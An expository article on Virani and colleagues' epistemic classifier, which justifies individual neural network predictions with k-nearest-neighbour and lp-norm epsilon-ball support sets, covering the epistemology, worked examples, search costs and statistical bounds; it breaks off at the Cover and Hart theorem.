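# Nearest-neighbour and lp-norm support sets for justifying individual neural network predictions

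## Why a single prediction needs its own justification

A neural network classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from training examples, which are inputs already labelled with the correct class. A support set is the group of training examples closest to a new input. It can contain the k nearest examples, however far away they are, or every example within a fixed distance, with distance measured by an lp norm. If the labels in the support set agree with the network's prediction, the prediction counts as justified. If the labels conflict, or if no example is near enough, the training data do not establish that the prediction is reliable.

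Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020) proposed this test in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, working at General Electric's research laboratory. They had industrial control and health care in mind, where one or two mistakes can do irreparable damage even if the model performs very well on average.

### From an input to a probability

The network under examination (the base classifier, in what follows) takes in a list of numbers, for an image the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the list by a table of weights, adds an offset and sets any negative result to zero. In the notation of Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, layer k computes

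$$g^{(k)}(x) = \max\{0,\; W^{(k)} g^{(k-1)}(x) + b^{(k)}\}, \qquad g^{(0)}(x) = x,$$

where training has fixed the weights W and the offsets b. Engineers call the step that removes negative numbers a ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The list of numbers that leaves a layer is that layer's activation. In image networks the early layers respond to basic shapes and the later ones to more abstract features, as Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, note, so two photographs can be far apart as pixels and close together as activations.

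The last layer produces one score per class, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. These values obey the axioms of probability, but nothing guarantees that predictions with probability 0.67 are correct 67% of the time, as *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out.

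### Why accuracy and softmax do not vouch for one case

Suppose a neural network labels a camera image "human". People usually rely on such a label because the network scored well on examples held back from its training. Virani and colleagues reject this as a justification for a single prediction, because overall accuracy does not show which predictions are wrong. A network with 94% accuracy misclassifies six images in a hundred, and this image may be one of them. The accuracy figure also applies only to images like those in the test.

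Each input gets its own softmax probabilities, but these don't suffice to justify a prediction, because the top probability can be high even when the input belongs to none of the network's classes. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities for a network with standard training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network misclassified 5.8% of the test photographs, yet its top probability averaged 98%, about four points above its accuracy. The average was still 84% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 87% on random noise.

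The usual way to use these numbers is a softmax threshold, which accepts a prediction when the top probability exceeds a cut-off. But the top probabilities can be so close together that the cut-off separates few predictions. *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to protect classifiers against copying, reports a median top probability above 0.99999 for its CIFAR-10 network, so a cut-off of 0.99 would accept more than half of the images.

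Some of this can be corrected. Temperature scaling, a simple method, divides all scores by one constant before the softmax. It aims for calibration, which means that nine in ten of all predictions with probability 90% should be right. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that the method works well and that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, need less correction than older convolutional ones. But calibration still describes a group of predictions, and it holds only while new inputs resemble those used for the correction.

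Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks give high-confidence predictions far from the training data. For almost any input x and any margin ε > 0, some multiple αx receives a softmax probability of at least 1 − ε for one class. This happens because a ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so a straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one piece and stays in it. From there on, the scores grow in proportion to the distance, and so do the gaps between them. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.67; five times as far out, scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 0.993. Temperature scaling does not solve the problem, because dividing the scores by a constant only delays the growth, and neither does any other rule that uses only the output. The theorem requires inputs that can be scaled without limit. Images have a fixed range of brightness, so for them the evidence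 is empirical and comes from Tang and colleagues.

Retraining helps more than repairing the output. Tang and colleagues added artificial in-between images to the training data and penalised confident predictions on them. The average top probability on house numbers fell from 84% to 13%, while test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. On photographs from a hundred other classes, the average top probability was still 65%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one "none of these" class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the limit, as inputs move far from the training data.

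Radial basis function networks are an older design whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues also proved that, far from all of those points, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability. An ordinary network's softmax has no such term for distance, but a support set can add one from outside the network, without retraining.

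### Ambiguous data and missing data

Two pneumonia patients may have identical readings in their records, yet one dies and the other recovers. More records of the same kind would not settle what happens to a third patient with those readings. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it comes from variability in the available information. If all the training records describe adults and the new patient is a child, the uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from missing information, and records of children would reduce it.

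A softmax output can represent the adults' case well enough by giving death and recovery about equal probability. For the child, the output may be anything, including 0.98. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects warnings about this problem from 2016 to 2024, including the conclusion of van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) that the softmax distribution reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

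Virani and colleagues criticise existing methods for conflating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but their own terms also blur the distinction. They describe conflicting labels among the neighbours as a degree of epistemic uncertainty, although overlapping classes are the standard source of aleatoric uncertainty. Their usage is defensible because they treat a conflict as a sign that more information is needed, and another blood test might well distinguish the two patients. An ambiguity is final only if no further measurement could resolve it. In practice, conflicting neighbours are still a reason to find out more about this patient, while an absence of neighbours is a reason to doubt that the network's training data covers such patients at all.

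Either finding can lead to abstention, which means declining to act on the prediction and usually passing the case to a person. Hein and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who checks the diagnosis and a second set of sensors in a self-driving car. Abstention closely resembles what philosophers call suspension of judgement. In *Epistemic Justification*, Long imagines a detective who has two equally likely suspects for a one-person crime and simply declares one of them guilty. An ordinary classifier does the same with every ambiguous input, because it always outputs some class.

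### Answering with similar past cases

Doctors often reason from patients they remember. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, imitates this by retrieving the most similar past cases and adapting their solutions. It is still used in medicine. For example, *CogCBR*, a framework that screens walking patterns for signs of neurodegenerative disease, uses the retrieved cases as its explanation.

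*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) dates the idea of using such cases to explain a neural network to 1999. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers, describing 21 distinct systems, in which a network made the predictions and a separate case-based system on the same data explained them. Two groups developed the idea independently. In South Korea, Shin and Park searched for neighbours among the raw inputs, but gave more weight to features that had more influence on the network's predictions. One of their measures set a feature to zero and recorded how much the prediction changed. In Los Angeles, Rich Caruana and colleagues used a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They measured the straight-line distance between the hidden-layer activation for a new patient and that of every training patient, and presented the nearest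 patients as the explanation. Support sets on hidden layers are built the same way. Caruana's group did not publish detailed results or user trials, and few researchers later followed up the hidden-layer approach, perhaps because distances between activations are harder to interpret than distances between symptoms.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, varied the features of a new case slightly and recorded the black box's outputs. They then fitted a linear model to those outputs and used its coefficients to decide which features should count in the search for the nearest case. The nearest case is not always the most convincing one. To support the prediction that a driver is over the alcohol limit, a past driver who drank less and was still over it is stronger evidence than a nearly identical driver. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining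 insight through Case-Based Explanation*, concluded that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings.

These systems showed cases to a person, who then judged whether the resemblance was good. An example from Keane and Kenny shows why that step mattered. A network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the nearest training images are labelled 0 but look like sixes, so a person can see at once what went wrong.

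Virani and colleagues at GE (AAAI 2020) automated the judgement. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) had already searched a network's layers for neighbours and scored their agreement as "credibility". The GE researchers replaced that score with three verdicts, "I know", "I may know" and "I don't know", and called the combined system an epistemic classifier. The verdict depends only on the neighbours' labels. For the mislabelled sixes, a support set drawn from those images would contain only zeros, in full agreement with the wrong prediction.

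### The prediction as a belief

Virani and colleagues at GE turned to philosophy for the meaning of "know". *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional analysis, in which knowledge has three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: the claim must be true, the person must believe it, and the belief must be justified. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does. Virani and colleagues credit the theory to Plato, but the encyclopedia's account of its history casts doubt on this. Socrates does observe in Plato's *Theaetetus* that true opinion falls short of knowledge, but the three-part analysis was first spelled out in the twentieth century, by philosophers who were attacking it.

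In the GE version, the belief is the network's output, read as "I believe input x is of class y", and the support set provides the justification. This version drops the truth condition because nobody has the true label at the moment of prediction. The GE paper also describes most scientific knowledge as justified belief in this sense, resting on experiment or proof.

Dropping the truth condition is a larger concession than it looks, because most epistemologists hold that nobody can know a falsehood. A justified belief, however, can be false, as Long explains with the example of a realistic hallucination of a tree. Without the truth condition, "I know" means that the nearby training labels agree with the output, and experiments have to measure how often such outputs are correct.

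A person can also have good reasons for a belief without holding it for those reasons. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and comes to believe in the danger because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, a network computes its prediction from its weights, and the search for neighbours is a separate step. The weights were trained on those same examples, so the connection is closer than Ingrid's to her evidence, but agreement among the neighbours does not prove that they influenced the prediction.

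### Evidence or track record

Support sets fit evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified when the evidence about the matter at hand supports it. The main rival view is reliabilism. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when the process that produced it yields a high proportion of truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives perception and memory as examples of reliable processes, and wishful thinking as an example of an unreliable one. People who trust a network because of its test accuracy are applying reliabilism. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that most people adopt this attitude to machine learning without noticing, and that it does not suffice when a decision also needs a moral justification.

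Durán defends reliabilism in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, but wants a broader track record than accuracy, one that includes sound engineering, good scientific practice, and acceptance by the communities concerned after open debate. Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces, and which scored roughly 95%. Durán argues that no such score justifies the belief that somebody is a criminal because of the shape of their mouth. Support sets offer no protection against that mistake, because the neighbours would come from the same labelled photographs and, in a network that separates those labels well, would usually agree with the prediction.

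The two views are closer than they seem, because of what philosophers call the generality problem. When a man looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and believes he sees a maple, the process behind his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a tree in good light, and each has its own success rate. Likewise, a prediction is an output of the network, and also an output of the network on an input whose neighbours all carry the predicted label. A support set picks out the narrower process. Virani and colleagues in effect evaluate their method this way, since they report the accuracy of the predictions marked "I know", which is the sort of truth-ratio Goldman had in mind. On this reading, they object to ordinary test accuracy because it averages over too broad a process.

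A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. Edmund Gettier made this problem famous in 1963. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) applies a standard example, a sheep in a field, to language models, and the example also fits classifiers. Suppose a network sorts photographs by the animal in them, and nearly every green hillside in its training set is labelled "sheep". A new photograph shows a green hillside with a white boulder in the middle. The activations depend on the grass and the pale shape, the nearest training examples are all labelled "sheep", and the network predicts "sheep". A sheep does stand behind the boulder, almost out of view. The prediction is true and matches its neighbours' labels, but it is right by luck, because the prediction and the support set would have been the same without the sheep. An accuracy test would count the prediction as correct, and revealing the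 fault would require photographs of empty hillsides.

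## How a support set is built and read

An epistemic classifier consists of a trained network, one or more of its layers, and a rule for finding neighbours in each of those layers. For every input, it outputs the network's predicted class unchanged, together with one of the three verdicts. Virani and colleagues split the work into a preparation step that runs once and a short procedure that runs for each new input.

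### From training examples to labels

A program first runs every training example through the network and saves its label and its activation at each chosen layer. At a layer with 64 neurons, each example becomes a point with 64 coordinates. The program then arranges each layer's points in a search tree so that it doesn't have to compare every new input with every stored point. The last step is to choose the size of the neighbourhoods using validation data, which are labelled examples not used in training.

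A new input x goes through the network in the usual way. This produces the prediction g(x) and, as a by-product, the activation h_i(x) at each chosen layer i. The program then looks for training examples with similar activations. The k-NN neighbourhood consists of the k nearest ones. The epsilon-ball neighbourhood consists of every example z in the training set X that lies within a fixed distance:

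$$B_i(x) = \{\, z \in X : \lVert h_i(x) - h_i(z) \rVert_p \le \varepsilon_i \,\}.$$

The double bars stand for the lp norm. For a list of differences u, it is

$$\lVert u \rVert_p = \Big( \sum_j |u_j|^p \Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert_\infty = \max_j |u_j|.$$

So l1 adds up the absolute differences, l2 is straight-line distance, and l-infinity takes only the largest difference. Write N_i(x) for the neighbourhood in layer i, whichever kind it is, and f(z) for the label of training example z. The support in that layer is the set of labels found there:

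$$S_i(x) = \{\, f(z) : z \in N_i(x) \,\}.$$

A support set lists each label once, however often it occurs. Forty-nine neighbours of class B and one of class A give the same support, {A, B}, as one of class B and forty-nine of class A. This makes the method sensitive to labelling errors. If 1% of the training labels are wrong at random, ten neighbours will all have correct labels about 90% of the time, but fifty neighbours only about 61%.

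### Combining layers and reaching a verdict

The next step merges the supports from the chosen layers, I, into one set of justified classes:

$$J(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } S_i(x) = \varnothing \text{ for any } i \in I, \\ \bigcup_{i \in I} S_i(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If one layer has no neighbours at all, the result is empty, whatever the other layers contain. Otherwise J(x) includes every label that occurs in any of the layers. The verdict follows from comparing this set with the prediction:

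- "I know" (IK) if J(x) contains the predicted class and nothing else
- "I may know" (IMK) if J(x) contains the predicted class and at least one other
- "I don't know" (IDK) if J(x) does not contain the predicted class

Virani and colleagues call the union a liberal rule because a class remains a candidate if even one layer supports it. The rule is strict about IK, however, because a prediction is labelled IK only if every neighbour in every chosen layer has the predicted label. With neighbourhoods of fixed size, adding a layer can turn an IK into an IMK or an IDK but can never create a new IK. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Virani and colleagues report an epsilon-ball coverage of 79% with one layer and 59% with two, after tuning the radii for each case.

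Taking the union also understates direct contradictions between layers. Suppose the network predicts B, all the neighbours in an early layer belong to A, and all those in a late layer belong to B. The union is {A, B}, so the input gets the fairly mild verdict IMK, just as an input that lies between two overlapping classes would.

IDK covers two situations. In the first, some layer has no neighbours, so the input is unlike anything in the training set. In the second, every layer has neighbours, but none of them has the predicted label. The second is more alarming because the training data conflict with the network's prediction. A person might check the sensor in the first case and the prediction in the second. Virani and colleagues describe IDK mainly as a sign of extrapolation, but their formal condition includes both cases. To tell them apart, a program only has to check whether J(x) is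 empty. With k-NN neighbourhoods J(x) is never empty, so every IDK is of the second kind.

### A worked example with six training points

In this example, a layer has two neurons, so each activation is a point on a plane. Three training examples of class A have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three of class B have activations (3, 0), (4, 0) and (3, 1). The classifier uses only this layer, and the network predicts B for each input below unless stated otherwise.

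The first input has the activation (20, 0). Its three nearest neighbours are the three B examples, at distances of 16 to about 17, so with k = 3 the support is {B} and the verdict is IK. No example lies within an l2 distance of 1, so an epsilon-ball of that radius is empty and the verdict is IDK. The k-NN rule uses only the order of the distances, so an input can be arbitrarily far from every example and still have three nearest neighbours that agree. This is the main reason to prefer a ball when the concern is unfamiliar inputs.

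The second input, (2, 0.8), lies between the classes. Only three training points matter:

| Training point | Class | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | B | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | B | 1.8 | 1.28 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | A | 1.8 | 1.28 | 1 |

With the prediction, the data and a radius of 1.1 held fixed, the verdict depends on the norm. The l1 ball is empty, so the verdict is IDK. The l2 ball contains only (3, 1), so the verdict is IK. The l-infinity ball contains all three points, so the verdict is IMK. The l-infinity distance between two points is never greater than the l2 distance, which is never greater than the l1 distance, so moving from l1 towards l-infinity at a given radius can add neighbours but not remove any.

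Adjusting the radius to the norm removes part of the difference. An l1 ball of radius 1.5 would contain only (3, 1) and give IK. But no l-infinity ball can do this, because (3, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far away in that norm, so any ball that contains one also contains the other.

The verdict is also IDK when the support contradicts the prediction. Suppose the network predicts B for an input at (0.5, 0.3). All three A examples lie within an l2 distance of 1 from the input, and no B example does. The support is {A}, so the verdict is IDK, as it was for the remote point (20, 0) when using the ball.

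The abstract of the GE paper describes support based on lp norms in general, but the published experiments used l2. The extended version defines the epsilon-ball with l2 distance, and the results tables compare types of neighbourhood, not norms. Virani and colleagues chose l2 for what they describe as its mathematical convenience, and they worry that it matches similarity of meaning poorly in early layers. Trying another norm would take little programming, because they built their search trees with the Python library scikit-learn, and the same trees accept l1 and l-infinity, according to its *Nearest Neighbors* documentation.

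Ties cause a smaller problem. With k = 2 under l2, the nearest neighbour of (2, 0.8) is (3, 1), and two points of different classes are tied for second nearest. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the result in such cases depends on the order of the training data. Here, one order gives IK and the other gives IMK. Exact ties are rare among activations with many decimals, but duplicates and rounded measurements produce them.

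### Hybrid neighbourhoods

A ball of fixed radius may contain no training points around an ordinary input where the data are sparse, and far more than necessary where they are dense. Virani and colleagues therefore tried two ways of combining the ball with the k nearest neighbours. Hybrid H-1 uses the points in the ball, or the k nearest neighbours if the ball is empty. Hybrid H-2 uses both the points in the ball and the k nearest neighbours, but leaves the support set empty if the ball is empty.

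Iyer, Virani and colleagues, in *Mixed Initiative Approach for Reliable Tagging of Maintenance Records with Machine Learning*, mention a further option, which takes the k nearest neighbours but discards any that lie outside the ball. Their own experiments used plain k-NN. With k = 3 and an l2 radius of 1.1, the five rules treat the two inputs from the example as follows:

| Neighbourhood | Remote input (20, 0) | In-between input (2, 0.8) |
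|---|---|---|
| k-NN | IK | IMK |
| Epsilon-ball | IDK | IK |
| H-1: ball, or k-NN if the ball is empty | IK | IK |
| H-2: ball plus k-NN, unless the ball is empty | IDK | IMK |
| k nearest within the ball | IDK | IK |

H-1 accepts both inputs, while H-2 accepts neither. H-1 always marks at least as many predictions IK as the ball does, because it only adds evidence where the ball had none. H-2 requires a non-empty ball, agreement within it and agreement among the k nearest, so it can never mark more predictions IK than either of its components with the same settings. H-1 is hard to recommend for protection against unfamiliar inputs, since its fallback operates exactly when an input is far from the training data.

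### Which layers to use

Virani and colleagues choose the layers by judgement rather than by tuning. They argue that the output layer alone is too easy to fool, because an attack that changes the prediction may also move the activation among examples of the wrong class. The raw input alone takes a lot of computation to search, and lp distances between raw inputs may not reflect what the inputs mean. They recommend combining a layer near the output with a layer near the input, if the latter is practical to search. If the neighbours agree in both layers, a disturbance to the input has probably not changed the class.

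Their benchmark experiments did not really test this advice. For the digits, they used the second of two hidden layers, which has 32 neurons, and the layer of class scores. For German traffic signs, they used a 64-number averaging layer after the last convolution, and again the class scores. They did not use the raw input or the first hidden layer in any of the six benchmark networks. The results therefore describe support from late layers, where training has already separated the classes.

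The GE group's next paper, *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (Bhushan, Yang and colleagues, 2020), takes no support from early layers. The group argues that l2 distances in early convolutional layers do not reflect how similar two images look, so support from them often leads to IMK and IDK verdicts. They instead trained the classifier together with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. The code has 16 numbers, and the support consists of the labels of the k training images whose codes are nearest to the input's.

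A k-NN neighbourhood is never empty, so Bhushan and colleagues needed another way to catch unfamiliar inputs. They compare the rebuilt image with the original and, if the match is poor, add a dummy element to the justification set. A support of {B} becomes {B, dummy}, so a prediction of B gets IMK ("I may know") instead of IK. In this version, IMK can therefore mean either that the neighbours conflict or that the input looks unfamiliar. The original ball version gives an unfamiliar input IDK, so anyone who acts on the verdicts needs to know which version produced them.

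The cut-off for a poor match comes from the validation data. For the traffic signs, Bhushan and colleagues set it at the 70th percentile of each of two error measures, so at least 30% of ordinary validation images fail the check.

### Choosing epsilon and k

Virani and colleagues choose the radius epsilon to maximise coverage, the share of validation inputs that receive IK. Coverage is zero when the radius is so small that every ball is empty and every verdict is IDK, or so large that every ball contains all the classes and every verdict is IMK. It reaches its maximum somewhere between the two.

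For a single layer, two distances per input explain the whole curve. Let a be the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. The verdict is IK when

$$a \le \varepsilon < b.$$

The verdict is IDK when epsilon is below a, and IMK once epsilon has reached both a and b. For the input (2, 0.8) under l2, a is 1.02 and b is 1.28, so any radius epsilon between them gives IK. Coverage at a given epsilon is the fraction of validation inputs whose interval from a to b contains that epsilon. The best epsilon falls inside the most intervals, and a program can find it exactly by sorting the endpoints.

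The intervals also limit coverage, because an input whose b is no greater than its a cannot get an IK at any radius. In simulated data, Virani and colleagues found that the maximum coverage achievable with any epsilon fell from nearly 100% to about 44% as they spread the clusters out enough to overlap heavily.

With several layers, each needs its own radius, and an input is labelled IK only if every radius falls inside the corresponding interval. Virani and colleagues propose choosing the radii by grid search, which tries a fixed list of combinations, or by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next combination. Both are computationally practical because changing a radius doesn't require retraining the network or rebuilding the search trees, and the searches cover only one to three layers. Virani and colleagues also derive a bound for converting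 one layer's radius into a radius for the next, but it is loose in most directions.

The tuning has to use validation data rather than the training set. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so on the training set a radius close to zero would seem to justify every correct prediction.

Coverage never rises with k. With k = 1, a prediction is marked IK whenever its nearest neighbour has the predicted label, and adding neighbours can only introduce disagreement. Choosing k to maximise coverage would therefore always select k = 1. Virani and colleagues instead adjusted k until coverage was similar to that of the epsilon-ball, which also made the two easier to compare. Bhushan and colleagues chose 10 neighbours for handwritten digits and 50 for both traffic signs and photographs of clothing. Iyer and colleagues, working with aircraft maintenance records, treat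 k as a setting for the user to adjust. Raising it from 3 to 10 reduced coverage but made the predictions marked IK more accurate.

Even for epsilon, coverage is a questionable target, because it doesn't measure whether the accepted predictions are correct. Virani and colleagues justify it by observing that accuracy among IK predictions stayed high at every level of coverage, but they observed this on a simulated two-class problem. Validation data also resemble the training data, so they contain few of the unfamiliar inputs that the ball is meant to exclude, and the objective doesn't penalise a radius that would include them. A more careful procedure would set a minimum accuracy for IK predictions and then find the largest coverage that satisfies it.

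### The cost of exact search

The simplest search compares the new activation with every stored one. For N training examples and D numbers per activation, this takes about N × D steps. The traffic-sign training set has 34,799 images, so one search of the 64-number layer involves about 2.2 million coordinate differences, which an ordinary processor can compute in milliseconds. The activations for both layers fit into 10 megabytes. Storing the raw pixels instead, at 3,072 numbers per image, would take about 430 megabytes. Activations for a million images, at 2,048 numbers each, would take about 8 gigabytes per layer. Retraining the network changes all the activations, so they must all be recomputed.

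The GE researchers used ball trees to reduce the number of comparisons. A ball tree divides the points into groups, and those into smaller groups, and encloses each group in a sphere with centre C and radius r. By the triangle inequality, no point in the group can be closer to the input q than

$$d(q, C) - r.$$

If the distance from the input to a group's centre, minus the group's radius, is greater than epsilon, the search can skip the whole group. In the six-point example, a circle around the three B examples has its centre near (3.3, 0.3) and a radius of about 0.75. The input (20, 0) is 16.7 from the centre, so a single distance calculation shows that all three points are at least 15.9 away. A k-NN search works the same way, but uses the distance to the kth-nearest candidate found so far in place of epsilon.

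In favourable conditions, query time grows with the logarithm of N, which Virani and colleagues give as the average case. In many dimensions, however, the spheres overlap so much that few groups can be skipped. In *The Faiss library*, which describes a widely used search program from Meta, Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) state that exact tree methods are no faster than comparing everything when the dimension is large. Scikit-learn's automatic setting does not use trees above 15 dimensions, a limit that even the 16-number code of Bhushan and colleagues would exceed. Trees can still do well on data with a simple underlying structure, which late-layer activations may have, but for sets as small as GE's the choice of search method hardly matters.

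### Approximate search for large models

Virani and colleagues suggested locality-sensitive hashing for larger problems. This method projects the points onto random directions and cuts each direction into segments, so that nearby points tend to fall in the same segment. The query then needs to be compared only with the points that share its segments. The method has since become less favoured for this purpose, because the random directions are chosen without regard to how the data are distributed. Douze and colleagues report that partitions learned from the data perform much better in practice.

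Two index designs now dominate. An inverted file groups the stored vectors into clusters and searches only those whose centres are nearest to the query. A graph index links each vector to some of its neighbours and to a few distant vectors, and the search follows these links towards the query. Douze and colleagues consider graphs a good option below about a million vectors, if memory is plentiful. They recommend inverted files for collections that fit into memory only after compression. The largest system they describe holds 1.5 trillion vectors, compressed to 54 bytes each, and takes about one second per query.

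Language models need this kind of scale because every word or word fragment (token) in a text counts as a separate example. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) describes models that look up similar contexts in a store with one high-dimensional vector per token. Such stores are usually shrunk by product quantization, which cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the closest entry in a short list. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) reports stores of up to billions of tokens and combines this compression with an inverted file. These systems use neighbours to improve predictions rather than justify them, but a support set for a large language model would face the same search problem.

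Researchers have studied searching within a radius much less than searching for the k nearest neighbours, although it need not be slower. In *Range Retrieval with Graph-Based Indices*, Manohar, Kim and Blelloch (2025) adapted graph search to find all vectors within a radius and tested it on collections of up to 100 million vectors. On a million encoded web queries, their method answered over 100,000 radius searches per second, against about 30,000 searches for the ten nearest, with each type of search roughly 90% accurate by its own measure. Similarly, in *Vector search with small radiuses*, a 2024 study of inverted-file indexes, results for small radii stopped improving after the search had visited about 8 of 65,536 clusters, while k-NN results kept improving.

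Manohar and colleagues also show that more queries have a neighbour within a fixed radius as a collection grows. In one set of image encodings, 97% of queries had no neighbour within the radius among a million vectors, but only 81% had none among 100 million. An epistemic classifier whose training set keeps growing would likewise give fewer IDK verdicts due to empty support sets at the same radius epsilon, so epsilon needs retuning.

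For a support set, it matters most which neighbours an approximate search misses. If the search misses every member of a small ball, an IK becomes an IDK, and a person checks a prediction that was fine. Manohar and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they stopped searches that seemed to be finding nothing. Stopping early more than halved the search time in one case, but in some collections it cut off queries that did have neighbours.

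It is more dangerous for an IMK to become an IK, which happens if the search misses the one neighbour with a conflicting label. A search that finds 90% of neighbours on average may miss that one about a tenth of the time, or more often if the misses are not random. They are probably not random here, because the clusters of an inverted file are likely to follow the classes in late layers. A search that visits only the nearest cluster will therefore tend to find only one label. Visiting more clusters reduces the risk. Compression also causes errors near the edge of the ball, but a program can correct most of them by searching a slightly larger radius and recomputing the candidates' exact distances.

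Theoretical guarantees for approximate search usually concern distance rather than labels, so they do not ensure that the verdict stays the same. *On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2026) proves bounds for c-approximate search, which may return any point whose distance is at most c times that of the true nearest neighbour. For the input (2, 0.8), the nearest point under l2 is the B example at distance 1.02, and an A example lies at 1.28. With c = 1.3, a search could return the A example and still satisfy its guarantee. If k = 1 and the prediction is B, this would change the verdict from IK to IDK.

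## What mathematics says about nearness and agreement

### How verdicts change with neighbourhood size

As epsilon grows, the ball keeps every training example it already contains and may take in more, so the set of justified classes J(x) can gain labels but never lose any. This also holds with several layers, because J(x) stays empty until every layer has a neighbour and is then a union of sets that only grow. The verdict depends on whether J(x) contains the predicted class and whether it contains any other class. Once either is true, it stays true as epsilon grows. An input can therefore move from IDK to IK and then to IMK, or straight from IDK to IMK, but never back.

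Virani and colleagues remark that, over a whole test set, the share of IDK verdicts can only fall as epsilon grows, and the share of IMK verdicts can only rise. Coverage is zero at both extremes but need not have a single peak in between. Suppose half the inputs come from a dense region and get IK at radii between 0.1 and 0.3, while the other half come from a sparse region and get IK between 1 and 3. Coverage rises to 50%, falls to zero and rises to 50% again, and no single radius works for both regions. A search for the best epsilon should therefore cover the whole range instead of stopping at the first peak.

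Neighbourhoods also nest as k grows, provided the program breaks ties the same way each time, so IDK can again only fall and IMK can only rise. But coverage can only fall, because no input can move from IDK to IK. When k-NN gives IDK, all the neighbours have labels other than the predicted class, so adding an example of that class produces a conflict.

The hybrid rule H-1 breaks this pattern because it uses the k nearest neighbours when the ball is empty. For the in-between input of the worked example, with k = 3, H-1 gives IMK at a radius of 1, IK at 1.1 and IMK again at 1.3. Enlarging the radius from 1 to 1.1 improves the verdict but leaves less evidence for it, because a single neighbour replaces three conflicting ones.

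### How much a few agreeing neighbours prove

Let q be the local rate of other classes, meaning the probability that an example drawn from the immediate surroundings of the input has a label other than the predicted one. If k draws are independent, they all have the predicted label with probability (1 − q)^k. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-q)^k = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

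Any higher rate would produce unanimous agreement less than 5% of the time. A uniform prior on q gives a lower estimate, with a posterior mean of 1/(k + 2).

| Agreeing neighbours | 95% upper bound on q | Average estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 50 | 6% | 2% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

For large k the bound is close to 3/k, so halving it takes twice as many neighbours. For an epsilon-ball, k is the number of examples inside the ball. The GE rule sets no minimum, so a ball with one example of the predicted class gives IK, just as a ball with three hundred does. A program could easily report the count next to the verdict.

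High accuracy among IK predictions doesn't contradict these bounds. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 inputs lie where every example has the same label, and 100 lie where 30% of examples have another label. The network predicts the more common class everywhere, and k is 3. All of the 900 get IK and are correct. Of the 100, about 34 get IK, because 0.7³ is 0.34, and about 10 of those are wrong. Accuracy among IK predictions is then 98.9%, yet an IK in the mixed region is wrong 30% of the time. The average is high mostly because most inputs lie where all the labels agree. Three neighbours aren't enough to tell which region an input is in, so the objection to judging single predictions by overall accuracy also applies, in a weaker form, to IK accuracy. Conformal prediction, which calibrates scores on held-out examples, also gives guarantees about averages.

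Assuming that neighbours are independent draws overstates the evidence from their agreement. If ten neighbours are video frames of the same traffic sign, they amount to roughly one draw. Two layers often return the same examples, so agreement in both adds less evidence than doubling k would. Training also moved the activations of these examples towards others with the same label, so their agreement is partly a product of training. Held-out examples would be a fairer sample of the surroundings, but holding them out would leave less labelled data for training.

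### The limit theorem of Cover and Hart

Cover and Hart (1967) worked out what happens to nearest-neighbour classification when the number of training examples grows without limit. With two classes, let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. No classifier can have an error rate below

$$R^* = E[\min(\eta(X),\, 1 - \eta(X))],$$

which statisticians call the Bayes error. The rule that copies the label of the single nearest neighbour has a limiting error rate of

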